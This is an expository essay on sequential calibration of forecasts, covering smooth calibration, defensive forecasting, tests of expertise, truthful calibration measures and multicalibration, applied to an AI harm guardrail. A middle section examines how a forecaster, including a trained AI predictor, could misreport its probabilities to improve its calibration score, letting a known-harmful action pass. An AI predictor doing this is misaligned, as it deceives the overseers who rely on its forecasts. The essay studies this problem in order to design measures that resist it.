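Suppose it rains on exactly half of all days, and a forecaster says 0.5 every day. The calibration error is then zero. Now suppose each forecast moves by a different tiny amount, to 0.500001, 0.499998 and so on. Each forecast value now occurs only once, and a single day is either wet or dry, so each day adds about 0.5 to the calibration error. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that these tiny changes raise the error from zero to a fixed fraction of $T$, the number of days.

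The formula has this defect because it treats every forecast value as a separate category, however close the values are. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins, but the same problem can then appear at the bin edges. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example in which the forecast is just below 0.5 for one kind of day, which is always dry, and just above 0.5 for another, which is always wet. With an odd number of equal bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the binned error is zero. With an even number, an edge separates them and the error is close to 0.5.

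Two other measures avoid the jump. Smooth calibration error treats nearby forecast values as nearly the same:

$$\text{smCE}(T) = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)$$

Here $f$ is a weighting function with values between −1 and 1 that can't change faster than its input, so moving a forecast by 0.001 changes its weight by at most 0.001. If forecasts near 0.3 have been too low, a function with a small bump around 0.3 will detect the error. But no such function can give very different weights to 0.499998 and 0.500001, so errors in opposite directions at those two values largely cancel. Without the limit on how fast $f$ can change, the formula would give the standard calibration error.

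*Distance to calibration* is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with tiny movements, changing every forecast back to 0.5 would calibrate them, so the distance is tiny. Błasiok and colleagues proposed this measure in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) and proved that smooth calibration error is within a constant factor of a closely related distance. The standard calibration error is never smaller than the distance to calibration, because replacing each forecast value with the actual frequency of events at that value is one way to calibrate a record, though a smaller change is often enough.

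### Defensive forecasting

Even a deterministic forecaster can succeed if the calibration measure is continuous. Vovk and colleagues developed defensive forecasting by adding a third player, Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. Skeptic buys a number of tickets that cost $p_t$ each and pay 1 if the event happens (a negative number means selling). Skeptic gets rich if the forecasts are bad in a way that the betting strategy exploits. For instance, one strategy makes Skeptic rich if the average forecast stays too far from the average outcome.

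Suppose that Skeptic must reveal, before each forecast, how many tickets they would buy or sell at each possible price, and that this number changes continuously with the price. If Skeptic would buy at some prices and sell at others, the forecaster announces a price at which Skeptic would do neither. Such a price exists because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. If Skeptic would buy at every price, the forecaster says 1, and each ticket costs as much as it can ever pay. If Skeptic would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0, and Skeptic earns nothing from the sales. Skeptic's capital cannot grow in any of these cases, whatever the outcome.

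In the simplest use of this idea, the only requirement is that the total of the forecasts match the number of events. The forecaster says 1 if there have been more events than predicted so far, and 0 otherwise. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that this rule amounts to repeating the previous outcome. The totals never differ by more than one event, but if wet and dry days alternate, every rain forecast after the first is wrong.

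Calibration requires a match near every forecast value, so the algorithm has to consider where its past misses occurred. In each round it does the following:

1. For each past round $i$, take the miss, $y_i - p_i$.
2. For each candidate forecast $p$, add up the misses, giving more weight to rounds whose forecasts were close to $p$.
3. Announce a $p$ at which this weighted sum is zero. If the sum is positive for every $p$, announce 1, and if it is negative for every $p$, announce 0.

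In symbols, the weighted sum is

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{i<t} K(p, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)$$

where $K$ is the weight. A simple choice that meets the mathematical requirements is $K(p,q) = 1 - |p-q|$. In the first round there are no misses and any forecast will do, so let it be 0.5. If the first five outcomes are then 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the game goes as follows.

| Round | Weighted sum of past misses | Forecast | Outcome | Miss |
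|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero everywhere | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |
| 2 | Positive everywhere | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 3 | Zero at 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 |
| 4 | Zero at 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 5 | Zero at 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 6 | Zero at 0.55 | 0.55 | | |

Before round 4, the forecaster has missed by +0.5 twice when forecasting 0.5 and by −1 once when forecasting 1. For a candidate $p$ of 0.5 or more, the first two misses have a combined weighted value of $1.5 - p$ and the third has one of $-p$. Their sum, $1.5 - 2p$, is zero at 0.75. Events have been more frequent than forecast near 0.5 and less frequent near 1. These errors balance at 0.75, so the record gives no reason to expect a miss in either direction there.

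To see why this works in the long run, multiply every pair of misses together, weight each product by $K$, and add up the results, including each miss paired with itself. Call the total $V$. A new round changes $V$ by

$$2\,(y_t - p_t)\,S_t(p_t) + (y_t - p_t)^2$$

The algorithm chooses $p_t$ so that the first term is never positive, and the second is at most 1. So $V$ is at most $T$ after $T$ rounds. A large smooth calibration error would require a large $V$. For this choice of $K$, the general bound in Perdomo and Recht's tutorial implies that this error is below $1.6\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, without averaging over random choices, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

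Dawid's adversary doesn't contradict this. Against this adversary, the same algorithm's first forecasts are 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.58, 0.36 and 0.54, and later ones gather around 0.5. Forecasts just below 0.5 are always too low and those at or just above it are always too high, so the standard calibration error doesn't improve. But Vovk and colleagues point out that someone who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places couldn't detect the problem.

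They also ran the algorithm on simulated data with a much narrower weight, so that only very similar forecasts counted. On 1,000 fair coin tosses, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the share of heads so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose when the ones began, but stalled for a while around 0.5. In this one artificial test, the algorithm adjusted to changes without any advance information about them. The weight can also depend on how similar the cases are, for example in season or air pressure, so that the forecasts draw on more than the record of past forecasts.

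To control the standard measure, a forecaster can run the algorithm in private and randomly round each forecast to one of the two nearest grid values. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a private forecast of 0.43 becomes 0.4 with probability 70% and 0.5 with probability 30%. Perdomo and Recht show that with about $T^{1/3}$ grid values, the gap at each value is then very likely to be at most of order $T^{2/3}$. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves a more general version, in which blurring a discontinuous test makes it continuous and turns a deterministic method into a randomized one. For yes-or-no outcomes, the forecaster never needs to randomize between more than two values.

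### A simpler method for distance to calibration

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) presents a method simple enough to run by hand. The method keeps a record for a hypothetical forecaster who can see slightly into the future.

The imaginary forecaster uses the grid $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. Before each round, they pick two neighboring values such that events have not been too rare at the lower one or too frequent at the higher one. Such a pair always exists, because events can't be too rare at a forecast of 0 or too frequent at a forecast of 1, so the direction of the error must change somewhere in between. The imaginary forecaster then sees the outcome and announces the higher value if the event happened, and the lower one if it didn't. This moves the gap at the announced value toward zero, or past it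 by less than one event. No gap exceeds 1, so the calibration error of the imaginary record is at most $m + 1$.

A real forecaster can't wait for the outcome, but can find the same pair of values and announce either one. The real forecast is then within $1/m$ of the imaginary one in every round, so the total difference is at most $T/m$. The distance to calibration is therefore at most

$$\frac{T}{m} + m + 1$$

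which is $2\sqrt{T} + 1$ when $m = \sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, the forecaster needs only a table of 1,001 running totals, and ends up within 2,001 of perfect calibration, or an average of 0.002 per forecast. Like defensive forecasting, this method is deterministic and its guarantee holds for every sequence.

### How small the error can get

Nobody knows the best possible rate for the standard measure. Foster and Vohra's $T^{2/3}$ was the best upper bound for more than two decades. The best lower bound was $\sqrt{T}$, which follows from fair coin tosses, until Qiao and Valiant raised it to $T^{0.528}$ in 2021. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) improved both bounds in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They proved that an adversary can force an error of order $T^{0.54389}$, even without reacting to the forecasts, and that some forecaster can do better than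 $T^{2/3}$ by an amount they didn't calculate.

Their proofs turn the problem into a game on a row of cells, which stand for ranges of probability from low to high. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other player may erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and then must put a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few.

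A plus marks a forecast value at which events have been too frequent. If the next event's true probability is lower than that value, the forecaster can announce the value again, which tends to reduce the excess. This is why a move to the left of a plus allows the second player to erase it. A minus works the other way around. The signs left at the end represent errors that the forecaster never had a chance to repair.

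In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better strategy for the second player and gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. If this player can keep the number of signs to order $n^{\alpha}t^{\beta}$ after $t$ rounds on $n$ cells, with $\alpha + \beta = 1 - \varepsilon$, then some forecaster has an expected calibration error of order

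$$T^{\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the old $T^{2/3}$. They achieved an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.034, which gives $T^{0.662942288}$.

Their proof relies on Hart's minimax argument and so doesn't provide an efficient algorithm. Zhang had constructed one in July 2026, with an exponent below 2/3 that Zhang didn't calculate. Its running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, or more than $10^{21}$ steps for a million rounds, so it is efficient only in the theoretical sense that its running time is polynomial in $T$.

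The rate for smooth calibration error and distance to calibration is now settled, although Qiao and Zheng's *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) left a gap. It proved that a forecaster can keep both to order $\sqrt{T}$, but only that an adversary can force $T^{1/3}$. It also proved that the distance to calibration can be kept to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$ on fair coin tosses, even though the number of heads typically differs from $T/2$ by about $\sqrt{T}$. The forecaster can respond to a surplus of heads by forecasting slightly more than 0.5 until the surplus is gone, and this slight bias adds very little to the distance.

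Ji and Gu closed the gap in November 2026 with an adversary who penalizes this correction. When more events have occurred than the forecasts predicted, the adversary makes further events more likely. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster has to forecast well above 0.5, a bias large enough to show up in the smooth calibration error. If the surplus or deficit reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$, the adversary repeats the same outcome for the rest of the game so that the imbalance can never shrink. Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth calibration error of at least $9\sqrt{T}/155$. Ji and Gu developed parts of the proof with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. A version of the adversary that ignores the actual forecasts forces an error of the same order.

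The table shows these results as average errors over a million rounds. The figures for the standard measure are rough because they use 1 for the unknown constants.

| Measure | A forecaster can achieve | An adversary can force | Average error over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration error | $T^{0.662942288}$, by randomizing | $T^{0.54389}$ | Between 0.0018 and 0.0095 |
| Smooth calibration error | $1.6\sqrt{T}$, without randomizing | $9\sqrt{T}/155$ | Between 0.00006 and 0.0016 |
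| Distance to calibration | $2\sqrt{T}+1$, without randomizing | $9\sqrt{T}/310$ | Between 0.00003 and 0.002 |

The recent progress on the standard measure matters more for theory than for practice. Over a million rounds, it would reduce the average error from 0.01 to 0.0095 if the constants were equal. Neither figure is very reassuring for a guardrail. An average error of 0.01 over a million rounds is a total error of 10,000, which could all come from 50,000 actions that the predictor gave a 2% chance of causing harm but that caused harm 22% of the time.

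### Thresholds and the choice of measure

The smooth measures have better rates, but they can miss errors that matter to a guardrail. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with forecasts above 0.05. If 5% of actions always cause harm and get a forecast of 0.0499, while the other 95% are harmless and get 0.0501, the guardrail allows every harmful action and blocks every harmless one. Yet changing all the forecasts to 0.05 would make them perfectly calibrated, so the average distance to calibration is only 0.0001. The standard measure, by contrast, gives an average error of about 0.095.

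Economists and computer scientists have therefore also studied a measure based on decisions, Hu and Wu's *calibration decision loss*. It is the most that someone can lose, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, by treating the forecasts as true probabilities instead of using the best rule for turning the same forecasts into decisions. Gopalan and Hu report that a forecaster can keep the total loss to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, which is a better rate than any forecaster can achieve for the standard measure.

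This again requires randomizing, because a deterministic forecaster would lose to Dawid's adversary. A guardrail that used such forecasts would have to decide at random whether to block some actions near its threshold. A designer could instead use smoothly calibrated forecasts and add random noise before comparing them with the threshold. According to Gopalan and Hu, the loss from doing so can be on the order of the square root of the average smooth calibration error. If the constant factor were 1, an error of 0.0016 would allow an average loss of 0.04.

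## Does a calibrated record show knowledge or honesty?

A forecaster with no theory can keep a calibrated record, so the record alone can't show that the forecaster knows anything. A forecaster who does know something can sometimes improve the record by misreporting what they know.

### Calibration without knowledge

In the two-context example, harm follows 3.45% of all actions. As with the 65% coin, a predictor can find this rate without any theory. If it gives every action a 0.0345 probability of harm, it is perfectly calibrated but understates the risk of an unusual action by a factor of more than 14. Its forecasts never cross the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail blocks nothing.

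Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated predictors can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Both can match their own records because each number is how often it rained over a different set of days.

Squared error does separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. Let $n(p)$ be the number of rounds with forecast $p$, and $\bar y(p)$ the share of those rounds in which the event happened. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

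$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,\big(p-\bar y(p)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,\bar y(p)\big(1-\bar y(p)\big)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part is zero if each forecast equals the frequency of the event among the cases given that forecast. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. It is zero if the event always happens after some forecasts and never after the others. A constant forecast puts all the cases in one group.

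| Forecasts (ordinary, unusual) | Calibration part | Refinement part | Squared error | Guardrail's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (0.01, 0.5) | 0 | 0.0219 | 0.0219 | All correct |
| Overall rate (0.0345 for both) | 0 | 0.0333 | 0.0333 | Allows everything |
| Settled Bayesian (0.01 for both) | 0.0006 | 0.0333 | 0.0339 | Allows everything |
| Informed but inaccurate (0.04, 0.3) | 0.0029 | 0.0219 | 0.0248 | All correct |

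The last forecaster has the worst calibration in the table and still makes every decision correctly, because its forecasts distinguish the two contexts.

Squared error and log loss are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. But neither can replace calibration as a check. The best possible forecaster of a fair coin has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, and nobody can tell from that figure whether the coin is random or follows a pattern the forecaster has missed.

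### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A stricter test than calibration might detect ignorance. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a tester, Alice, and an expert, Bob, who claims to know the true theory of how the data arise. Alice wants a test that the true theory is very likely to pass, so that she doesn't reject real experts. She also wants Bob to risk failing if he knows nothing. A test is *manipulable* if an ignorant Bob can choose his theory at random in a way that will probably pass, whatever the data are.

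An expert who knows nothing about what is being forecast can pass a calibration test, and the same is true of much broader classes of test. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if an informed expert is likely to pass a test based on a finite series of forecasts and outcomes, an ignorant expert can be just as likely to pass it. In 2008, Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Shmaya, extended this result to infinite series. These results cover tests that consider only the outcomes and the forecasts the expert actually made, not the forecasts the expert would have made if events had gone differently.

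The reason is the minimax theorem that Hart used for calibration. For any process that might generate the data, the true theory would probably pass. Under certain mathematical conditions, there is then one way of choosing a theory at random that passes with almost the same probability whatever the process. The argument uses only the fact that the test is fair to real experts, so a cleverer test of the same kind would have the same weakness. Alice can't fix this by picking such a test at random and keeping her choice secret, because Bob can prepare for the whole range of tests she might pick.

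Suppose Alice offers Bob a contract that pays him 1 for his theory but fines him 10 if it fails a test that the true theory passes 99% of the time. If Bob knows the truth, he expects to earn 0.9. If he knows nothing but can manipulate the test, he can still expect almost 0.9, so he accepts the contract too. Alice therefore learns nothing about Bob's knowledge from his acceptance or from the test result.

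Olszewski and Sandroni add that the same theorems are good news for anyone who only wants calibrated forecasts. But such forecasts may never get close to the true probabilities.

### How to catch an ignorant forecaster

Alice can demand Bob's whole theory in advance, including what he would forecast after every possible history. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that such a test can resist manipulation, but their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test without that assumption. In their test, Alice lists infinite sequences of outcomes so that every finite run of outcomes begins at least one of them. Around each listed sequence, she marks off a region of sequences that start the same way. She makes the regions small enough that Bob's theory gives them almost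 no total probability, apart from any it gives the listed sequences themselves. The theory fails if the data fall inside the regions however small she makes them.

The true theory passes this test with probability one. However an ignorant Bob randomizes, he is certain to fail on some sequences, so in the worst case he would lose 9 under the contract. But these sequences are typical only in the topological sense that Belot used. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that the test is likely to reject an ignorant expert in practice. For any finite list of processes that might generate the data, Bob can still make himself almost certain to pass.

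Another option is to restrict the processes that might generate the data. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes that the true process is exchangeable and constructs a test that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. The test works with ordinary forecasts, but it requires an assumption about how the data arise, which calibration was supposed to avoid.

Computational limits also offer some protection, because the minimax theorem proves that Bob has a strategy but doesn't show how to compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a fast test and a data-generating process such that any ignorant forecaster who can fool the test must be able to solve very hard computational problems. Their result doesn't make ordinary calibration harder to fake, since defensive forecasting is easy to run.

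The most practical method is for Alice to compare Bob with a rival and check which of them gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes an earlier result that, when one expert knows the true process and the other doesn't, there is a test that either identifies the informed expert or finds the ignorant one's forecasts close to the informed one's. In the two-context example, a predictor with the true probabilities gains about 0.062 nats per case over one that always predicts 0.0345. After 1,000 typical cases, the evidence favors the informed predictor by about $10^{27}$ to one, although both are calibrated.

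*Cross-calibration*, which *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) also discusses, checks calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. When the rival says 0.5 and Bob says 0.0345, harm will follow about half the time, so Bob fails the test. Both methods need a rival who knows something Bob doesn't, so they won't expose a gap in knowledge that the two predictors share.

Alice could also try to design a better contract. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that she can do this if real experts can gather more information before they forecast. The chance to learn raises their expected earnings, so they may accept terms that an impostor would refuse.

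### When a false forecast improves the record

A well-informed forecaster can have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a forecaster has given 100 actions a 4% chance of harm, and only two did harm, two fewer than predicted. The forecaster knows that the next two actions will both do harm. Forecasting 100% for each would leave the calibration error at 2. Forecasting 4% would reduce the error to 0.08, because there would be four harms in 102 actions against a prediction of 4.08, but the guardrail would then allow both harmful actions.

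This works because calibration error adds up positive and negative misses before taking the absolute value, so a deliberate miss can cancel an accidental one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a pattern of outcomes in which the trick never fails. In every three-day cycle, a fair coin toss decides whether it rains on the first day, the second day is always dry, and the third is always wet. The forecaster knows this. The table shows what can happen if it rains on the first day.

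| Day | True probability | Outcome | Honest forecast | Strategic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | Dry | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Rain | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration error | | | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total squared error | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the first day is dry, the strategic forecaster predicts 0.5 on the third day instead. Over 300 days, the honest forecaster's calibration error averages about 4, while the strategic forecaster's is always zero. The honest forecaster does better on squared error because it scores each day separately.

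The problem extends beyond this pattern. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster has a smooth calibration error of order $\sqrt{T}$, but another strategy reduces the error to a power of $\log T$. Cancellation also helps explain how Dagan and colleagues improved on the old $T^{2/3}$ rate for standard calibration error. Hart's proof achieves that older rate with honest but rounded forecasts.

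A forecaster can gain from dishonesty even in the *batch* setting, where all forecasts are due before any outcomes are known. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, under every previously known calibration measure, replacing all the forecasts with their average never worsens the score.

Among 9,500 ordinary cases, the number of harms will differ from its expected value by about 7.7 on average by chance, and among 500 unusual cases by about 8.9. A predictor that forecasts the true probabilities therefore has an average total error of 16.7. A predictor that forecasts 0.0345 for every case has an average error of only 11.8, because all the cases fall under one forecast value and the two deviations sometimes cancel. Someone choosing between them by calibration error would tend to choose the constant predictor, which blocks nothing.

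### Measures that reward the truth

A calibration measure is *truthful* if forecasters who know the true probabilities minimize their expected error by reporting them. Proper scoring rules are truthful, but even a perfect forecaster's loss doesn't shrink toward zero. A useful calibration measure must shrink toward zero for calibrated forecasts but not for miscalibrated ones.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose fixing this by computing the smooth calibration error on every possible subset of the rounds and averaging the results. A forecaster can't rely on a new miss to cancel an old one, because a subset may include only one of them. In the three-day pattern, the honest and strategic forecasters have exactly the same expected error under this measure. In general, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

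Hartline and colleagues achieved exact truthfulness in the batch setting, for independent outcomes. Their measure splits the forecasts at a random cutoff $q$ between 0 and 1, adds up the misses on each side, and squares the two totals:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{t:\,p_t<q}(p_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{t:\,p_t\ge q}(p_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

For honest forecasts, the expected squared difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events is the variance of the number of events. Variances of independent events add up, so the total is the same however the forecasts are grouped. In the example with 9,500 ordinary and 500 unusual cases, the variances are about 94 and 125, and they total 219 whether or not the cases share a forecast value. Forecasting 0.0345 every time therefore does only as well as forecasting the true probabilities. If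 chance also decides how many of the 10,000 cases are unusual, the constant forecast's expected squared difference rises to 333, and the true probabilities do better. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to questions with more than two possible answers.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when forecasts come one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can be exactly truthful. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether it rains on each of the first ten days, and rain is certain on the next ten. The first ten days have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being dry. If they are, an honest forecaster's record looks badly miscalibrated, with ten forecasts of 50% and no rain on those days. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% through the wet days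 ends up with rain on ten days out of twenty, which matches the forecasts.

Histories like this are so rare that the incentive to lie can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and add a small amount of squared error. Under the resulting measure, an honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable by a proportion that shrinks almost exponentially with the number of rounds.

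The problem is harder for guardrails, because they act on thresholds. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study measures that limit how much anyone can regret trusting the forecasts instead of the best single fixed forecast. They prove that if such a measure also gives a low error to honest forecasts of fair coin tosses, there are situations where an honest forecaster's error grows in proportion to $T$, while a dishonest forecaster can keep it to order $\sqrt{T}$.

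This conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary with a little random noise. Qiao and Zhao's own measure, step calibration, adds up the misses on all forecasts at or below a cutoff, using the cutoff that gives the largest total. At a cutoff of 0.05, this compares predicted with actual harm among the actions the guardrail allows, which is close to what its users need to know. Averaging over random subsets of rounds again makes the measure nearly truthful, given the noise, though a constant forecast of 0.0345 would still do well on it.

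A truthful measure removes a reason to lie but doesn't test for knowledge. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a forecaster can keep their measure to order $\sqrt{T}$ against an adaptive adversary, so someone with no theory of the outcomes can score well. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) uses a more demanding check, which requires separate calibration on forecasts well above the true probability, well below it, and close to it. Errors from frequent misreporting then can't cancel across these groups. But the check works only if the tester can see the true probabilities. The context reveals them in that proof but seldom does in practice.

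### Is a calibration algorithm strategic?

In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The predictor's answers should depend only on its prior, its class of theories and its data, not on any preference about their effects.

A predictor can have either calibration or honesty without the other. The settled posterior in the two-context example is non-strategic but badly calibrated. Defensive forecasting has a calibrated record, at least by the smooth measure, but it chooses each forecast to balance past errors. In its simplest form, it repeats the previous outcome, which is hard to describe as an honest opinion about the next one.

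Defensive forecasting is strategic in the game theorist's sense, because it chooses forecasts to pass a test. Bengio and colleagues worry instead about a system that selects its answers for their effects on the world. Defensive forecasting solves an equation built from past forecasts and outcomes. It would produce the same number however people were going to use it, and no better estimate is being hidden. A system can therefore choose forecasts to pass a test without having any goal in the world.

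This is a good reply for a fixed rule, but it doesn't make the forecasts safe to act on. The forecaster who gave a 4% chance of harm to two actions that were certain to cause harm may have been aiming only for a calibrated record. The reply is also weaker for a neural network that developers train to minimize calibration error over long runs, because such training could favor a network that computes an accurate probability internally and reports a different one. If the forecasts influence the outcomes, the training could also favor self-fulfilling forecasts.

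The Scientist AI design excludes part of this risk. Under the design, developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by their errors after deployment, and the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. Online calibration needs a memory of past forecasts and outcomes, so it would have to run outside the predictor, in the surrounding code that Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to audit. Developers could train the predictor itself with a proper scoring rule, under which offsetting an earlier miss does not improve the score. With squared error, each of the false 4% forecasts would receive a penalty of 0.92, and an honest forecast of 100% would receive none.

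## How does multicalibration protect particular kinds of case?

In the two-context example, a predictor that gives every action a 0.0345 chance of harm passes an overall calibration check, even though half of the unusual actions do harm. Checking the unusual actions separately would reveal the error. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

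### Calibration within every group

Multicalibration comes from a paper on fairness, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017). Suppose a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage, and most members of some community are poor and unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm might give all of them the same low probability and look for useful distinctions among other applicants. Its forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the bank would turn away the members who could easily repay. If those members are identifiable from the data, requiring calibration for them as a separate group forces the algorithm to predict their repayment accurately.

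Let $g(x)$ be 1 if a case with context $x$ belongs to group $g$, and 0 otherwise. With forecast $p(x)$ and outcome $y$, the multicalibration error is

$$\max_{g} \sum_{v} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}\,(y - v) \,\big] \Big|$$

This is the average calibration error counting only the cases in one group, for whichever group makes it largest. The average runs over all cases, so small groups contribute little. A forecast of 0.0345 is too low by 0.4655 for unusual actions, but they are only 5% of cases, so the error is about 0.023. (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure each error relative to the size of the group, and set a minimum size.)

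*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker condition. It requires only that the average forecast in each group match the average outcome:

$$\max_{g} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, g(x)\,(y - p(x)) \,\big] \Big| \approx 0$$

Suppose half of unusual actions do harm. A predictor could use an irrelevant feature to split these actions in half, giving one half a probability of harm of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Its average forecast of 0.5 is correct for the group, so the predictor is multiaccurate there. But the guardrail would allow the actions with a forecast of 0, and half of those do harm. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires unusual actions with a forecast of 0 to be harmless.

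### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to reach multicalibration from a fixed set of past cases:

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Look for a group and a forecast value such that, within the group, outcomes at that value differ from it on average by more than some tolerance.
3. Shift those forecasts by the average miss.
4. Repeat until no such group and value remain.

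Since groups can overlap, fixing one may spoil another, and it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof that it does uses squared error. Suppose the cases to be corrected make up a share $s$ of the total and have forecast $v$, and their average outcome is $v + b$. Shifting their forecasts by $\delta$ lowers their average squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(v+\delta-y)^2\big] = 2\delta b - \delta^2$$

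The reduction in squared error within the group is largest when $\delta = b$, where it equals $b^2$. Because the group makes up a share $s$ of all cases, the squared error over all cases falls by $s\,b^2$. A predictor that starts at 0.5 for every case has a squared error of 0.25. If the algorithm only corrects biases of at least 0.05 that affect at least 1% of cases, each correction reduces the squared error by at least 0.000025, so it can make at most 10,000 corrections.

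In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the bias from data. If the estimate is off by $e$, squared error falls by $s(b^2 - e^2)$, so a correction helps as long as the estimate is off by less than the bias. The algorithm also sorts forecasts into narrow bins.

The settled Bayesian predictor in the two-context example gives every action a 0.01 chance of harm. If the unusual actions are one of the groups the algorithm checks, it finds a bias of 0.49 on 5% of cases. One correction lowers the squared error by 0.05 × 0.49², or about 0.012, from 0.0339 to 0.0219. The forecasts then match the true probabilities, 0.01 for ordinary actions and 0.5 for unusual ones, and the guardrail blocks the unusual actions. The correction doesn't require a true theory or an explanation of why those actions are dangerous.

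The algorithm might instead begin with the group of all cases. It then takes a detour but reaches the same forecasts.

| Cases corrected | Share | Bias | Fall in squared error | Forecasts afterwards (ordinary, unusual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases with forecast 0.01 | 100% | +0.0245 | 0.0006 | 0.0345, 0.0345 |
| Unusual cases with forecast 0.0345 | 5% | +0.4655 | 0.0108 | 0.0345, 0.5 |
| All cases with forecast 0.0345 (now only ordinary ones) | 95% | −0.0245 | 0.0006 | 0.01, 0.5 |

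The same argument shows that multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can multicalibrate an existing predictor while raising its squared error by at most a small multiple of the tolerance. If the corrections change the forecasts a lot, they make them more accurate. A developer could therefore combine the two methods by starting from an approximate Bayesian posterior and correcting it.

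Reusing data is a more serious difficulty. The algorithm chooses each check based on earlier results from the same cases, so it can end up "correcting" patterns that arose by chance. Collecting fresh data for each check would prevent this but would waste data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead add carefully chosen noise to the results of the checks, a technique from privacy research. The results then reveal little about any single record, so the patterns the algorithm finds tend to hold for new cases too. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, study a version of the algorithm that companies can run at web scale. It repeatedly fits decision trees to the predictor's errors, using the current forecast as one of the inputs, and the trees find the miscalibrated regions without anyone specifying groups. Haimovich and colleagues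 prove that the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks toward zero, but they recommend stopping early and using a separate set of cases to decide when.

### When no group picks out the danger

Suppose the only groups are the days of the week, and each day brings the same mix of ordinary and unusual actions. A forecast of 0.0345 is then exactly right on average in every group. The predictor is perfectly multicalibrated, the algorithm has nothing to correct, and the guardrail allows every action.

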